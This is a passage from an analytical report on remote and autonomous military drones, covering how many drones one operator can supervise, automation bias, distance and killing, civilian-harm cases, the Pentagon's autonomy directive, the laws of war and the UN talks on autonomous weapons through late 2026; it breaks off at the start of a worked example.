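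If the story is true, those ten drones acted alone because somebody had set them to break contact, not because of jamming. The story may be impossible to verify. A drone without a link may leave no video or operator log, so investigators would have little to examine besides the wreckage.

Software can also make up for a bad link without choosing whom to attack. In July 2026 the Ukrainian company TenCore introduced a kit that lets its ground robots drive preset routes hands-free, according to Hudson Institute's *Ukraine Military Situation Report* (2026). A supply robot that keeps driving after losing contact may get stuck in a ditch, but it does not decide whether to kill anyone.

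### Planning to lose the link

In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, Daniels (2026) argues that US forces should assume connectivity will be poor or absent in most future operations. He expects cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons as well as jamming. He thinks AI could help systems keep track of a target after they lose contact with their operator, and help soldiers make sense of incomplete information.

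A drone can track a target without attacking it. A reconnaissance drone could follow a truck through five minutes of jamming and then let the operator decide what to do. This would preserve the operator's decision better than making them find the truck again. A one-way drone with a nearly empty battery can't wait, so the same tracking software completes the strike.

Daniels thinks the technology has advanced faster than the authority, testing and training that soldiers need to use it responsibly. He wants the Pentagon to clarify who has authority over an AI system throughout its life, and to test systems in battlefield conditions that were absent from the systems' training. In the Molniya example, that would mean deciding who may set the drone to continue without a link, and testing it on a road with buses.

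Companies that sell military AI, including Leidos and Primer AI, supported the report, which is a reason for some caution about its claims on how much AI the military needs. But fighting in Ukraine bears out its advice to plan for broken links.

### Contested links or kilometres?

Among the Russian drones in use in 2026, the most autonomous are not the ones with the most distant operators, so distance by itself does not force decisions onto machines. A person can steer a Geran over Kyiv from hundreds of kilometres away, while the V2U, which has come closest to full autonomy, usually flies only 40 to 60 kilometres.

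The history of both drones also suggests that the quality of the link affects how much Russia relies on autonomy. Early Shaheds flew to coordinates entered before launch, and nobody could redirect them. Russia then added Starlink and mesh radios, which gave distant operators more control over each attack. This control doesn't necessarily make the attacks more lawful, since operators have used it to hit civilian buildings. Russia also removed a modem from the V2U that depended on Ukraine's mobile network, and later added one that didn't. Russia hasn't explained either change, but both would make sense if its engineers use autonomy when they lack a dependable link and bring the operator back when they have one.

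Short-range drones show that contested links have done more than distance to drive autonomy in this war. In the jamming example, the operator had already lost control at five kilometres with an ordinary receiver, while another operator 15 kilometres away could keep steering through a fibre-optic cable.

Distance makes the link between operator and weapon harder to maintain. A diving drone drops below the operator's radio horizon sooner, a jammer gains a greater advantage over a direct radio link, and cable eventually becomes impossible. The operator then needs relays that the enemy can find or a satellite service that a company can switch off. An army that moves its operators back without paying for several independent links will probably end up relying on software to control the weapon when the first link fails.

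Better links would not end the pressure for autonomy, because even an army with a perfect connection to every drone would be short of pilots and time.

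## How well a distant person supervises and decides

Armies are short of drone pilots as well as dependable links. CSIS counts three to six people behind a strike, including a separate pilot for each drone. A strike with three drones therefore takes three pilots, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander, often to hit one target. If one pilot could fly all the drones in a strike, a team using three drones would shrink from six people to four, and a team using ten would shrink from 13 to four.

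This saving comes entirely from the pilots. The engineer must still prepare every drone, and the commander may have as many attacks to decide on as before. A pilot flying ten drones from safety may have less time to think about each one than a frightened pilot flying only one. This could offset the better judgement that supporters of distant operators expect safety to bring.

### How many machines one person can run

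Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can run with a measure called fan-out. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator then needs to spend on it:

machines per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a drone can fly alone for 10 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one operator can run 21 of them. If it can fly alone for only one minute, the operator can run three. Both totals include the drone the operator is attending to while the others fly alone.

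The formula does not include distance, so it gives the same number for an operator in a cellar near the front and one 1,000 kilometres away, unless a slow link makes each interaction longer. That number depends mostly on how much the machine can do by itself.

The formula also assumes that the operator never rests. Giving 21 drones 30 seconds each takes ten and a half minutes, and by then the first drone needs attention again. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Keeping the operator below that limit would lower the maximum of 21 drones to 14, and the maximum of three to two.

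Early experiments produced numbers in this range. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a study by Olsen and Wood in which people sent simulated robots on a search. The benefit of adding robots tailed off at about eight, although Olsen and Wood thought the limit would depend heavily on the task. Cummings and Mitchell list other simulations in which one person handled one to 12 aircraft or one to eight ground vehicles.

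### When several machines need attention at once

Fan-out works best when machines need help one at a time. If five drones each find a possible target at the same moment and the operator needs two minutes to decide on each strike, the last drone waits eight minutes before the operator looks at its target. In that time, a truck travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers four kilometres, and a small drone may run out of battery.

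The operator could shorten the queue by spending only 24 seconds on each target. The last drone would then wait about a minute and a half, but the operator would have only a fifth as long to think about each decision.

An operator can have this problem even when the average workload is low. If those five drones needed only one decision each per hour, the operator would be busy for ten minutes and free for fifty. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robotics paper with no military purpose, similarly estimates that one person looking after ten robots that occasionally need help during training would be busy between 8.5 and 30.8 percent of the time, depending on the task. *Reverse to Advance* warns that these averages put no limit on how many robots need help at once or how long they wait. It proposes staggering the robots' work and pausing any robot that is waiting for help. Pausing is fine in a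 laboratory, but a one-way attack drone can't pause for long.

Cummings and Mitchell corrected the formula by adding the time a machine spends waiting:

machines per operator = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Some of this waiting happens in a queue, while the operator deals with other machines. The rest happens because the operator has not noticed that a machine needs attention. Even short waits make a large difference:

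| Time a drone can fly alone | Attention it then needs | Waiting time | Drones per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 30 seconds | None | 21 |
| 10 minutes | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 11 |
| 10 minutes | 30 seconds | 2 minutes | 5 |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | None | 3 |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 2 |

In an experiment to measure real waits, 12 people each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission against enemy air defences. Nine of the 12 were military officers or officer trainees. The aircraft started with planned routes and targets, and the operators had to change the plans when something unexpected happened.

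Three people used each of four versions of the software. The simplest version showed a table of times, and the operator had to arm and fire every weapon. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

When the waits were included, the estimated number of aircraft per operator fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software. In the easier sessions, 63 percent of all waiting was due to operators not noticing a problem, and in the harder ones 72 percent was.

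Extra help from the software sometimes made matters worse. One version warned operators about busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes. The operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft.

With only three people per version, the exact percentages are weak evidence, and today's software is much better. But the failure to notice is still a concern for anyone planning to have one person watch many drones. Cummings and Mitchell add that people can lose track when they have too little to do, because they get bored or complacent.

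The version with the veto had the smallest drop, 36 percent. Part of its higher capacity comes from treating an operator's silence as approval. If the operator fails to notice an attack, the weapon still fires after 30 seconds, so the attack isn't delayed.

### One commander with a hundred robots

In later trials, one person had far more machines to supervise. DARPA's OFFSET programme held a series of exercises in mock towns at military training sites. One team designed its system so that a single operator could deploy and monitor up to 250 vehicles. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) reports that the team's actual fleet had 183 vehicles, with 44 ground robots and 139 small multi-rotor aircraft.

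*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied how hard the swarm's commanders had to work. The commanders chose a "play", a prepared set of moves for a group of robots, and made small adjustments to it rather than steering the vehicles. In an Oregon State University account, Adams compares this to a quarterback's job in American football. Each commander reported on workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes.

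Adams says in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that the commanders' estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that they completed their missions. According to ZME Science, having to invent new tactics or reassign robots caused more of the overload than the number of robots did.

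One person can therefore supervise a hundred robots, at least in this sense of supervising. Earlier research had put the limit at eight to twelve. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on another swarm system, explains that an operator can exceed that limit by sending one command to many robots, which takes much less time per robot. For example, a commander who takes 30 seconds to choose a play for 20 robots spends 1.5 seconds on each.

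This may be enough for sending robots to search a building. But if the robots are armed, they may meet 20 people, and a commander who chose the play before they went in can't have judged any of those people individually. The published results of the exercises cover workload and completed missions, so they don't show how well commanders would make such judgements.

### Fewer pilots in Ukraine

Ukraine has begun using one operator for several drones in combat, and the best-documented success is in supply. Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes the system used by the Da Vinci Wolves, an assault battalion. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly there without satellite navigation. The operator switches between them with a click and steers by hand only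 in the last few minutes. The battalion doubled its deliveries within a month.

The ministry does not give the number of drones per operator. If each drone could fly alone for 27 minutes and then needed three minutes of steering, one operator could handle ten under the basic formula. Launching the drones one by one helps because they don't all need steering at once. A drone carrying water can also usually wait or turn back without increasing anyone's risk of death.

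Bombers are a harder case. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, puts a whole raid under one pilot because people are scarce. The pilot's job could be much like the supply operator's if all five bombers attack positions that someone chose and checked before take-off. But if the pilot has to look for civilians or surrendering soldiers at each position, five drones could easily produce the eight-minute queue.

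Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* reports an Israeli company's claim that it has demonstrated one operator controlling several aircraft. To assess any such demonstration, it helps to know what the operator had to decide about each aircraft, because the number of aircraft is a poor guide to that.

### Following a machine's advice

Software can also shorten each decision by recommending an answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research on Maven, an American targeting system. With Maven's help, 20 people at a US Army corps performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Because the software did much of the larger staff's work, those 20 people also had to notice when it was wrong.

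Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their features and practised on five pictures. They then had either seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more pictures, in which parts of the aircraft were hidden.

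After most answers, participants received advice that the researchers attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background had a 20 percent chance of changing an answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 percent as background increased, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most. They explain that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, while those who know more learn its limits. People who had done well during practice also changed their answers less often.

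But changing an answer isn't always a mistake. About half of the advice was correct, and participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart loses little accuracy by taking advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who relies on AI than about who relies on it too much.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the other group.

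These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the others, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. The cadets also responded more to evidence of quality, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was supposedly well tested.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in 44 to 45 percent of trials, which would make too little trust a far bigger problem than too much. This figure is probably misleading. The cadets completed five easier rounds each and received AI advice in four of the nine conditions, which should give about 524 trials with advice. The analysis includes 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to include trials in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer, although the paper describes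 excluding these. A cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

Distrust of machines can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, so a safer, more distant crew might have done better.

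The cadets' results are encouraging, but real operators face conditions the test left out. An army would presumably not field software that was wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people make more automation-bias errors when software is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator who has seen a thousand correct recommendations may check the next one much less carefully than a cadet judging ten aircraft would.

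The test also couldn't measure what happens when software fails to raise an alert, because participants could only reconsider after receiving advice. Failing to notice a problem caused the most delay in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation. And the cadets took the test three years after the comparison group, by which time ChatGPT had made many people more familiar with AI's mistakes. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove military training made the difference.

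Neither experiment varied how far participants were from danger. All of them looked at pictures on a screen, so the results apply equally well to a commander in a forward bunker and a pilot in a distant city.

Better training would not prevent every bad approval either. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators of Israel's Lavender system had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They attribute Israel's use of the system to the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept. An operator who understands the software perfectly can still approve a strike on a doubtful recommendation if headquarters says to act on it.

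### Does distance make killing easier?

Mingus and Harris write in their Modern War Institute essay that game-like screens reduce targets to pixels and can weaken an operator's sense of the consequences. They offer no data for this, but two well-known laboratory studies give the claim some support.

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In one set of experiments, Milgram moved the man closer over four versions, each with 40 volunteers. When the man was in another room and volunteers could only hear him pound on the wall, 65 percent continued to the highest shock. When they could hear his voice, 62.5 percent did. The share fell to 40 percent when he was in the same room and 30 percent when they had to force his hand onto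 a metal plate.

Milgram also varied the distance between the volunteer and the person giving orders. When the experimenter left the room and gave instructions by telephone, only about 21 percent continued to the end. Some volunteers secretly gave weaker shocks than he had ordered.

A drone pilot is usually far from the victim but may have a superior in the room or watching the same video. If Milgram's results carry over, both conditions would make the pilot more likely to obey an order to kill. A watching superior could also make the pilot more likely to obey an order to hold fire, so the effect on civilians would depend on the orders.

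Abraham Rutchick and colleagues studied remote killing more directly in *Technologically facilitated remoteness increases killing behavior* (2017). Participants operated a machine that they believed killed ladybirds, although it harmed none. Those who controlled it over a video link tried to kill more ladybirds than those in the same room as the machine.

Both experiments were very different from war. Milgram's volunteers thought they were hurting an innocent man for the sake of science, and Gina Perry, a psychologist who later studied his archive, found that many had doubted the shocks were real. Soldiers have trained to kill enemies who may be trying to kill them or their friends. Rutchick's participants faced no threat from the ladybirds and did not have to tell combatants from civilians. The higher number of insects killed from another room is evidence about willingness to kill, but not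 much evidence about mistakes.

The experiments also mixed physical distance with how well the volunteer could see the victim. Milgram's most distant volunteers could not see the victim, but an FPV pilot 20 kilometres away may see a man's face more clearly than a rifleman 300 metres from him would.

Operators who can clearly see civilians may still attack them. In May 2025, the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian forces had deliberately used drones to attack civilians in and around Kherson, and that the killings were crimes against humanity. The drones had cameras, so the operators could see whom they were attacking, and many of the drones came from just across the Dnipro River. Commanders' orders, or their tolerance of such attacks, probably mattered much more than distance.

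### Distress among drone crews

Studies suggest that some members of American drone crews are troubled by killing through a screen, though distress is less common among them than among troops who deploy to war zones. This gives some reason to doubt that such killing feels like a game.

In *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators* (2014), Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 operators. They found that 4.3 percent had symptoms serious enough to meet the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 10 to 18 percent of military personnel returning from deployment. Fewer than 1 percent of drone operators had the diagnosis in their medical records, which could mean that some avoided seeking help, perhaps because a diagnosis can keep them from flying.

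Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) compared the records of 709 Air Force drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. The drone pilots had higher rates of mental health problems, but the difference largely disappeared when Otto and Webber adjusted for age, previous problems and other factors. Working at a distance apparently did little more to protect pilots' mental health than flying in a cockpit, although most pilots of crewed aircraft were also in much less danger than infantry.

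Distress is an unreliable measure of how drone crews feel about killing. In Air Force surveys, crews have often blamed their distress on long hours, changing shifts and understaffing. A pilot may be exhausted and miserable without thinking much about the people in the video, or may care a great deal about them and have no lasting symptoms.

There is much less research on Ukrainian drone operators. It relies heavily on interviews, and little of it compares to the large American surveys. An FPV pilot may chase a single soldier around a tree and watch him try to hide. The explosion cuts off the pilot's video, but the crew of a reconnaissance drone overhead may see the man die slowly. Ukrainian units also need video of successful strikes to earn points for equipment, so someone has to rewatch the footage.

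These operators face dangers that an American crew in Nevada does not. A pilot in a dugout may have lost friends to Rubicon and expect to be its next target, while his family lives under missile attack. If he later develops post-traumatic stress, researchers can't easily tell from a survey how much of it came from killing and how much from fear or grief. American crews can go home after a shift, but some find it hard to move between killing people and ordinary family life every day.

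Ukraine's shift to remote piloting allows a better comparison. Researchers could follow strike pilots who relocate from the front to a distant city but keep flying the same drone against the same kinds of targets. Interceptor pilots would be less useful to study because their targets have nobody aboard. If the strike pilots' symptoms eased after they relocated, that would suggest that danger at the front had caused many of those symptoms. It would not show whether the pilots had become more or less careful about whom they killed.

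### Telling civilians from fighters

A distant crew can watch people for hours and still misjudge them. In February 2010, a Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan. American helicopters then attacked the convoy, killing up to 23 civilians. The military investigator, Maj. Gen. Timothy McHale, criticised the Predator crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting, which had played down signs that children were present. The helicopter crews who fired were at the scene, but the attack was based on what the distant crew had reported.

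In Kabul in August 2021, American personnel tracked a white car for about eight hours before a drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general, Lt. Gen. Sami Said, found no violation of the law and blamed errors that included confirmation bias. The people watching had interpreted ordinary behaviour as support for what they already believed, and watching for longer gave them more behaviour to misinterpret.

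We can't estimate from these cases how often remote crews make mistakes. Crews have also called off attacks after seeing a child, but such decisions rarely lead to a public investigation.

*Changing of the Guard* (2013), an article by Sarah Holewinski and Larry Lewis, comes closest to a direct comparison. Lewis had analysed classified American data on air strikes in Afghanistan and found that drone strikes were about ten times as likely as strikes by crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties. Better training for drone crews might have narrowed the gap.

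That finding seriously challenges the view that distance by itself improves accuracy. But because the data are classified, outsiders can't check whether the drones had harder targets, such as individuals in villages, or whether their long surveillance revealed more of the casualties. The finding is also weak evidence about how drone operators compare with soldiers on the ground, because a fighter pilot is already several kilometres above the village.

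There is no public comparison, on equal terms, of the civilian harm caused by remote shooters and by shooters who are present. Without one, the laboratory studies of willingness and the surveys of distress can't show whether moving an operator back makes civilians safer. A remote pilot may find it easier to kill but also identify targets more accurately because nobody is shooting at him.

Ukraine may already have much of the footage for such a study. A unit could compare strikes its pilots made from near the front with strikes they made from a distant city, using the same type of drone. Reviewers who did not know where the pilot was could look for civilians, wounded soldiers and attempts to surrender. They would also need footage of flights on which the pilot decided not to attack, because strike videos leave out the people the pilot spared.

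## What the rules require of a distant operator

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, the laws of war and the December 2025 draft from the weapons talks in Geneva set no maximum distance between operator and target. They mostly cover what people must know and decide before an attack, and who is responsible afterwards. Their limits on area apply only to where a weapon may attack. None of these rules depends on whether moving an operator back makes civilians safer, which is still unclear.

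A limit on the operator's distance would be a poor safeguard. A 500-kilometre limit, for example, would rule out a pilot who steers an interceptor from 2,000 kilometres away and makes choices until the last instant, but would allow a soldier two kilometres from the treeline to launch a loitering munition that picks its own target.

### The Pentagon's directive

The main U.S. rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), which also defines semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Designers of both kinds must ensure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

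The Congressional Research Service explains that the US requirement for "appropriate" levels of human judgment means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. It doesn't require manual control, though people often take it to mean that somebody must approve each attack. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation.

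A commander could therefore study a stretch of sea, learn what a weapon does and release it there for an hour. That might satisfy the directive's requirement for human judgment, even if nobody sees the target ship before the weapon hits it. The Air Force's policy for collaborative combat aircraft is stricter because a person must approve every shot.

Much of the directive concerns design and testing. A weapon has to work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. It must complete an attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator before continuing, so a weapon that has lost its link has to break off.

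This is the closest the directive comes to a rule about distance. A missile that loses its link can still continue its attack if it is heading for the right ship, at the right time and in the right place. The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. It requires the Pentagon to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to an acceptable level, but not to eliminate that risk by never attacking.

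Autonomous weapons usually need two senior reviews as well. Before formal development, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon. Before it is fielded, the vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition must approve it. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs these reviews too, so the Pentagon can't avoid them for a drone like the Altius just by promising that an operator will choose each target.

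Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews, though not from the rest of the directive:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or mass attacks, if they target only equipment
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

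A supervised gun that shoots down incoming drones could therefore be mounted on a robot sent ahead of soldiers without a senior review, but a gun that selects infantry as targets would need one. The exemption for bases also covers a networked weapon located away from the base, so the directive explicitly allows some distance between a weapon and the people it protects.

The directive does not cover mines, unarmed vehicles or munitions that an operator guides by hand. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The directive is department policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

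### The overdue revision

President Trump gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), and required a review every year after that. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a critical notice from an American privacy group, gives the date of issue as 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September.

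The Pentagon had not published one by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report for China's state news agency, Xinhua. The 2023 version still appears to be the latest public text.

The memorandum only hints at what the new version will contain. It criticizes "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations and directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, which could mean fewer or faster reviews. But it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed.

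A strict reading would rule out a drone that nobody can contact after launch, while a looser one would allow the Pentagon to examine the wreckage and correct the software before the next flight.

The memorandum also holds commanders at every level accountable, but the obligations it lists in that passage concern free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. It does not establish who is responsible when a drone hits the wrong vehicle.

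Another clause addresses a problem that Ukraine had with Starlink. It requires agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. But a satellite link is not necessarily an AI system, so the clause might not stop a company from cutting off a distant pilot.

### What Congress requires

Congress has mostly asked the Pentagon to report what it does. Under the defence act for 2024, the secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the change. The 2025 act requires an annual report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives the directive's reviews. None of these provisions limits what a weapon may do or requires the Pentagon to report to the public.

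The 2027 defence bill may add to these rules. A Senate committee has approved new provisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but committee approval does not make them law.

### The laws of war

Unlike the Pentagon's directive, which applies only to American forces, the laws of war apply to every side, however far the person responsible for a strike is from the target. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and must avoid excessive civilian harm. They must also take precautions, which include doing everything feasible to verify the target and calling off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I, which sets out these duties in detail, but it accepts much of their substance.

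Distance can change what these duties require in practice, because what is feasible depends on the circumstances. A remote pilot who is out of danger, with a clear picture and half an hour to spare, can and should check more than a soldier under fire. A pilot whose screen has frozen can check very little, but a commander who expects this to happen can still take precautions before launch, such as choosing another weapon or time.

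Lawyers disagree about how verification works when software finds the target. *Target Selection by Machines*, an article from the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war, argues that an attacker must verify the particular person or object. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military targets doesn't establish that the vehicle a sensor has found is a launcher and not an ice-cream van. The article cites draft rules the Red Cross wrote in 1958, which required attackers both to choose a recognised category of military target and to identify the target itself.

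Sari (2026), in a working paper for the University of Exeter, divides verification into four steps: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the object legally, and confirming that it is the object to attack. He concludes that nobody can complete verification when they activate an autonomous weapon, because the weapon has not yet found its target. The remaining steps then fall to an operator with a communications link to the weapon or to the machine.

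According to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2023), others argue that a "specific military objective" can be a class of targets. On that reading, a commander could approve an attack on tanks in a particular valley and leave the weapon to find them.

This view fits some older practice, since sea mines and automatic ship defences already attack whatever matches a profile. It works best where almost no civilian object could match the profile. Something approaching a warship at twice the speed of sound is unlikely to be civilian, but a pickup truck near the front line could easily be.

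The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty to remove some of this uncertainty. In a working paper from August 2026, it proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. They could not attack a house, even if soldiers had turned it into a firing position. Nor could they attack petrol stations like those that V2U drones attacked in Kharkiv, even when a person could lawfully attack one because an army was using it.

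### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS expert group called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to provide it. States should limit the weapon's target types, where and how long it operates, and how many attacks it can make by itself. They should ensure that it cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention. The weapon should also have a timely means of deactivation "and/or" a way to destroy or disable itself. The "and/or" means that a weapon with no link to its operator could comply by self-destructing when its allotted time ran out.

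These were mostly things states "should" do, but the draft would have prohibited weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require.

The United States had already objected to the phrase about judgement and control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a campaigners' newsletter on the talks, the American delegation argued that governments interpret such terms differently. It preferred to spell out existing legal duties and practical ways to meet them. The complaint is fair, although "appropriate levels of human judgment" is hardly more precise.

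In September 2026, the group adopted its final report. Tan, relaying a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats pushed through the deletion of several safeguards on the last day of the talks, including requirements for predictable and reliable weapons and for human review of AI-selected targets before a strike. The Post cited three people and documents it had seen. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) gives a similar account but relays the same investigation, so it is not independent confirmation.

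The deletion of human review matters for distant operators because an explicit requirement to check a target before the strike would have been difficult to meet without a working link or a person near the weapon. The deletions don't show that the Pentagon will remove similar safeguards from its own directive. A government may reject a requirement in an international text that it is willing to impose on itself, because it can change its own policy whenever it likes.

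The report also changed the description of a lethal autonomous weapon. The earlier draft described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and other components. The new description refers to components "operating together" that can find, select and attack a target, causing death, without intervention by the person operating the system. The group's chair said the change made no real difference, but *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), a post also by Sari, argues that the new wording could cover a much looser network.

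Suppose one drone spots a vehicle, a computer in a distant city identifies it, and a second drone attacks. The first drone and the computer might count as parts of the weapon. States party to Additional Protocol I might then have to review the legality of both, although neither carries explosives.

In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the report left out some of the progress in the talks, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. That was the main question for the convention's review conference in November.

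Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding agreement. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States favoured voluntary standards, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

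*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of the conference. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft on the screen called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft called only for states to "elaborate" an instrument and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but other reports agree on the outcome.

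The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to write the text, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss chair called the agreement a "significant step forward", according to JURIST. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the founder of Lex International called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The agreement puts no new duty on anyone who operates a weapon.

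### What Washington and Beijing said

Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

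Even if it were put in writing, Bessent's version would not specify how a person must be involved. A person could be "involved" by approving each strike, or by signing the order that sent the machines out that morning. The two countries have been more specific about nuclear weapons. According to the White House's written account of their November 2024 meeting, Xi and President Biden both affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

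### A pilot who steers to impact from 2,000 kilometres away

The remote interceptor pilots in Ukraine target drones, which have nobody aboard. Suppose one of them instead steers an attack drone into a military truck 2,000 kilometres away.

The attack is lawful if the truck is a military target, the pilot has taken feasible precautions and the expected civilian harm is not excessive. The Pentagon's directive would probably not apply, because the pilot guides the munition by hand. If the drone also had terminal guidance, the directive would treat it as semi-autonomous but still not require senior review. The pilot remains a lawful target at any distance.

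If the truck turned out to be full of civilians, investigators would start with the pilot and the commander who ordered the strike. A pilot who recognised the passengers as civilians and attacked anyway could be guilty of a war crime, and so could a commander who ordered it. An honest and reasonable mistake usually isn't a crime, so the Kabul strike of 2021 could involve serious errors and still, in the inspector general's view, break no law. The state is responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation for an unlawful attack even if no individual is convicted.

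The rules are less clear when several people contribute to a mistake. The pilot may have relied on an observer in another city, who relied on an analyst's report that the truck carried ammunition. In Uruzgan, the helicopter crews fired because of what a distant Predator crew had told them. Each person may have acted reasonably on what the others said. The rules also don't specify how poor the picture or how long the delay must be before a pilot should call off the attack.

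### A drone that loses its link after a person picks the target

In the earlier Molniya example, an operator locked the drone on to a truck, a jammer cut off its commands, and the software switched to a bus.

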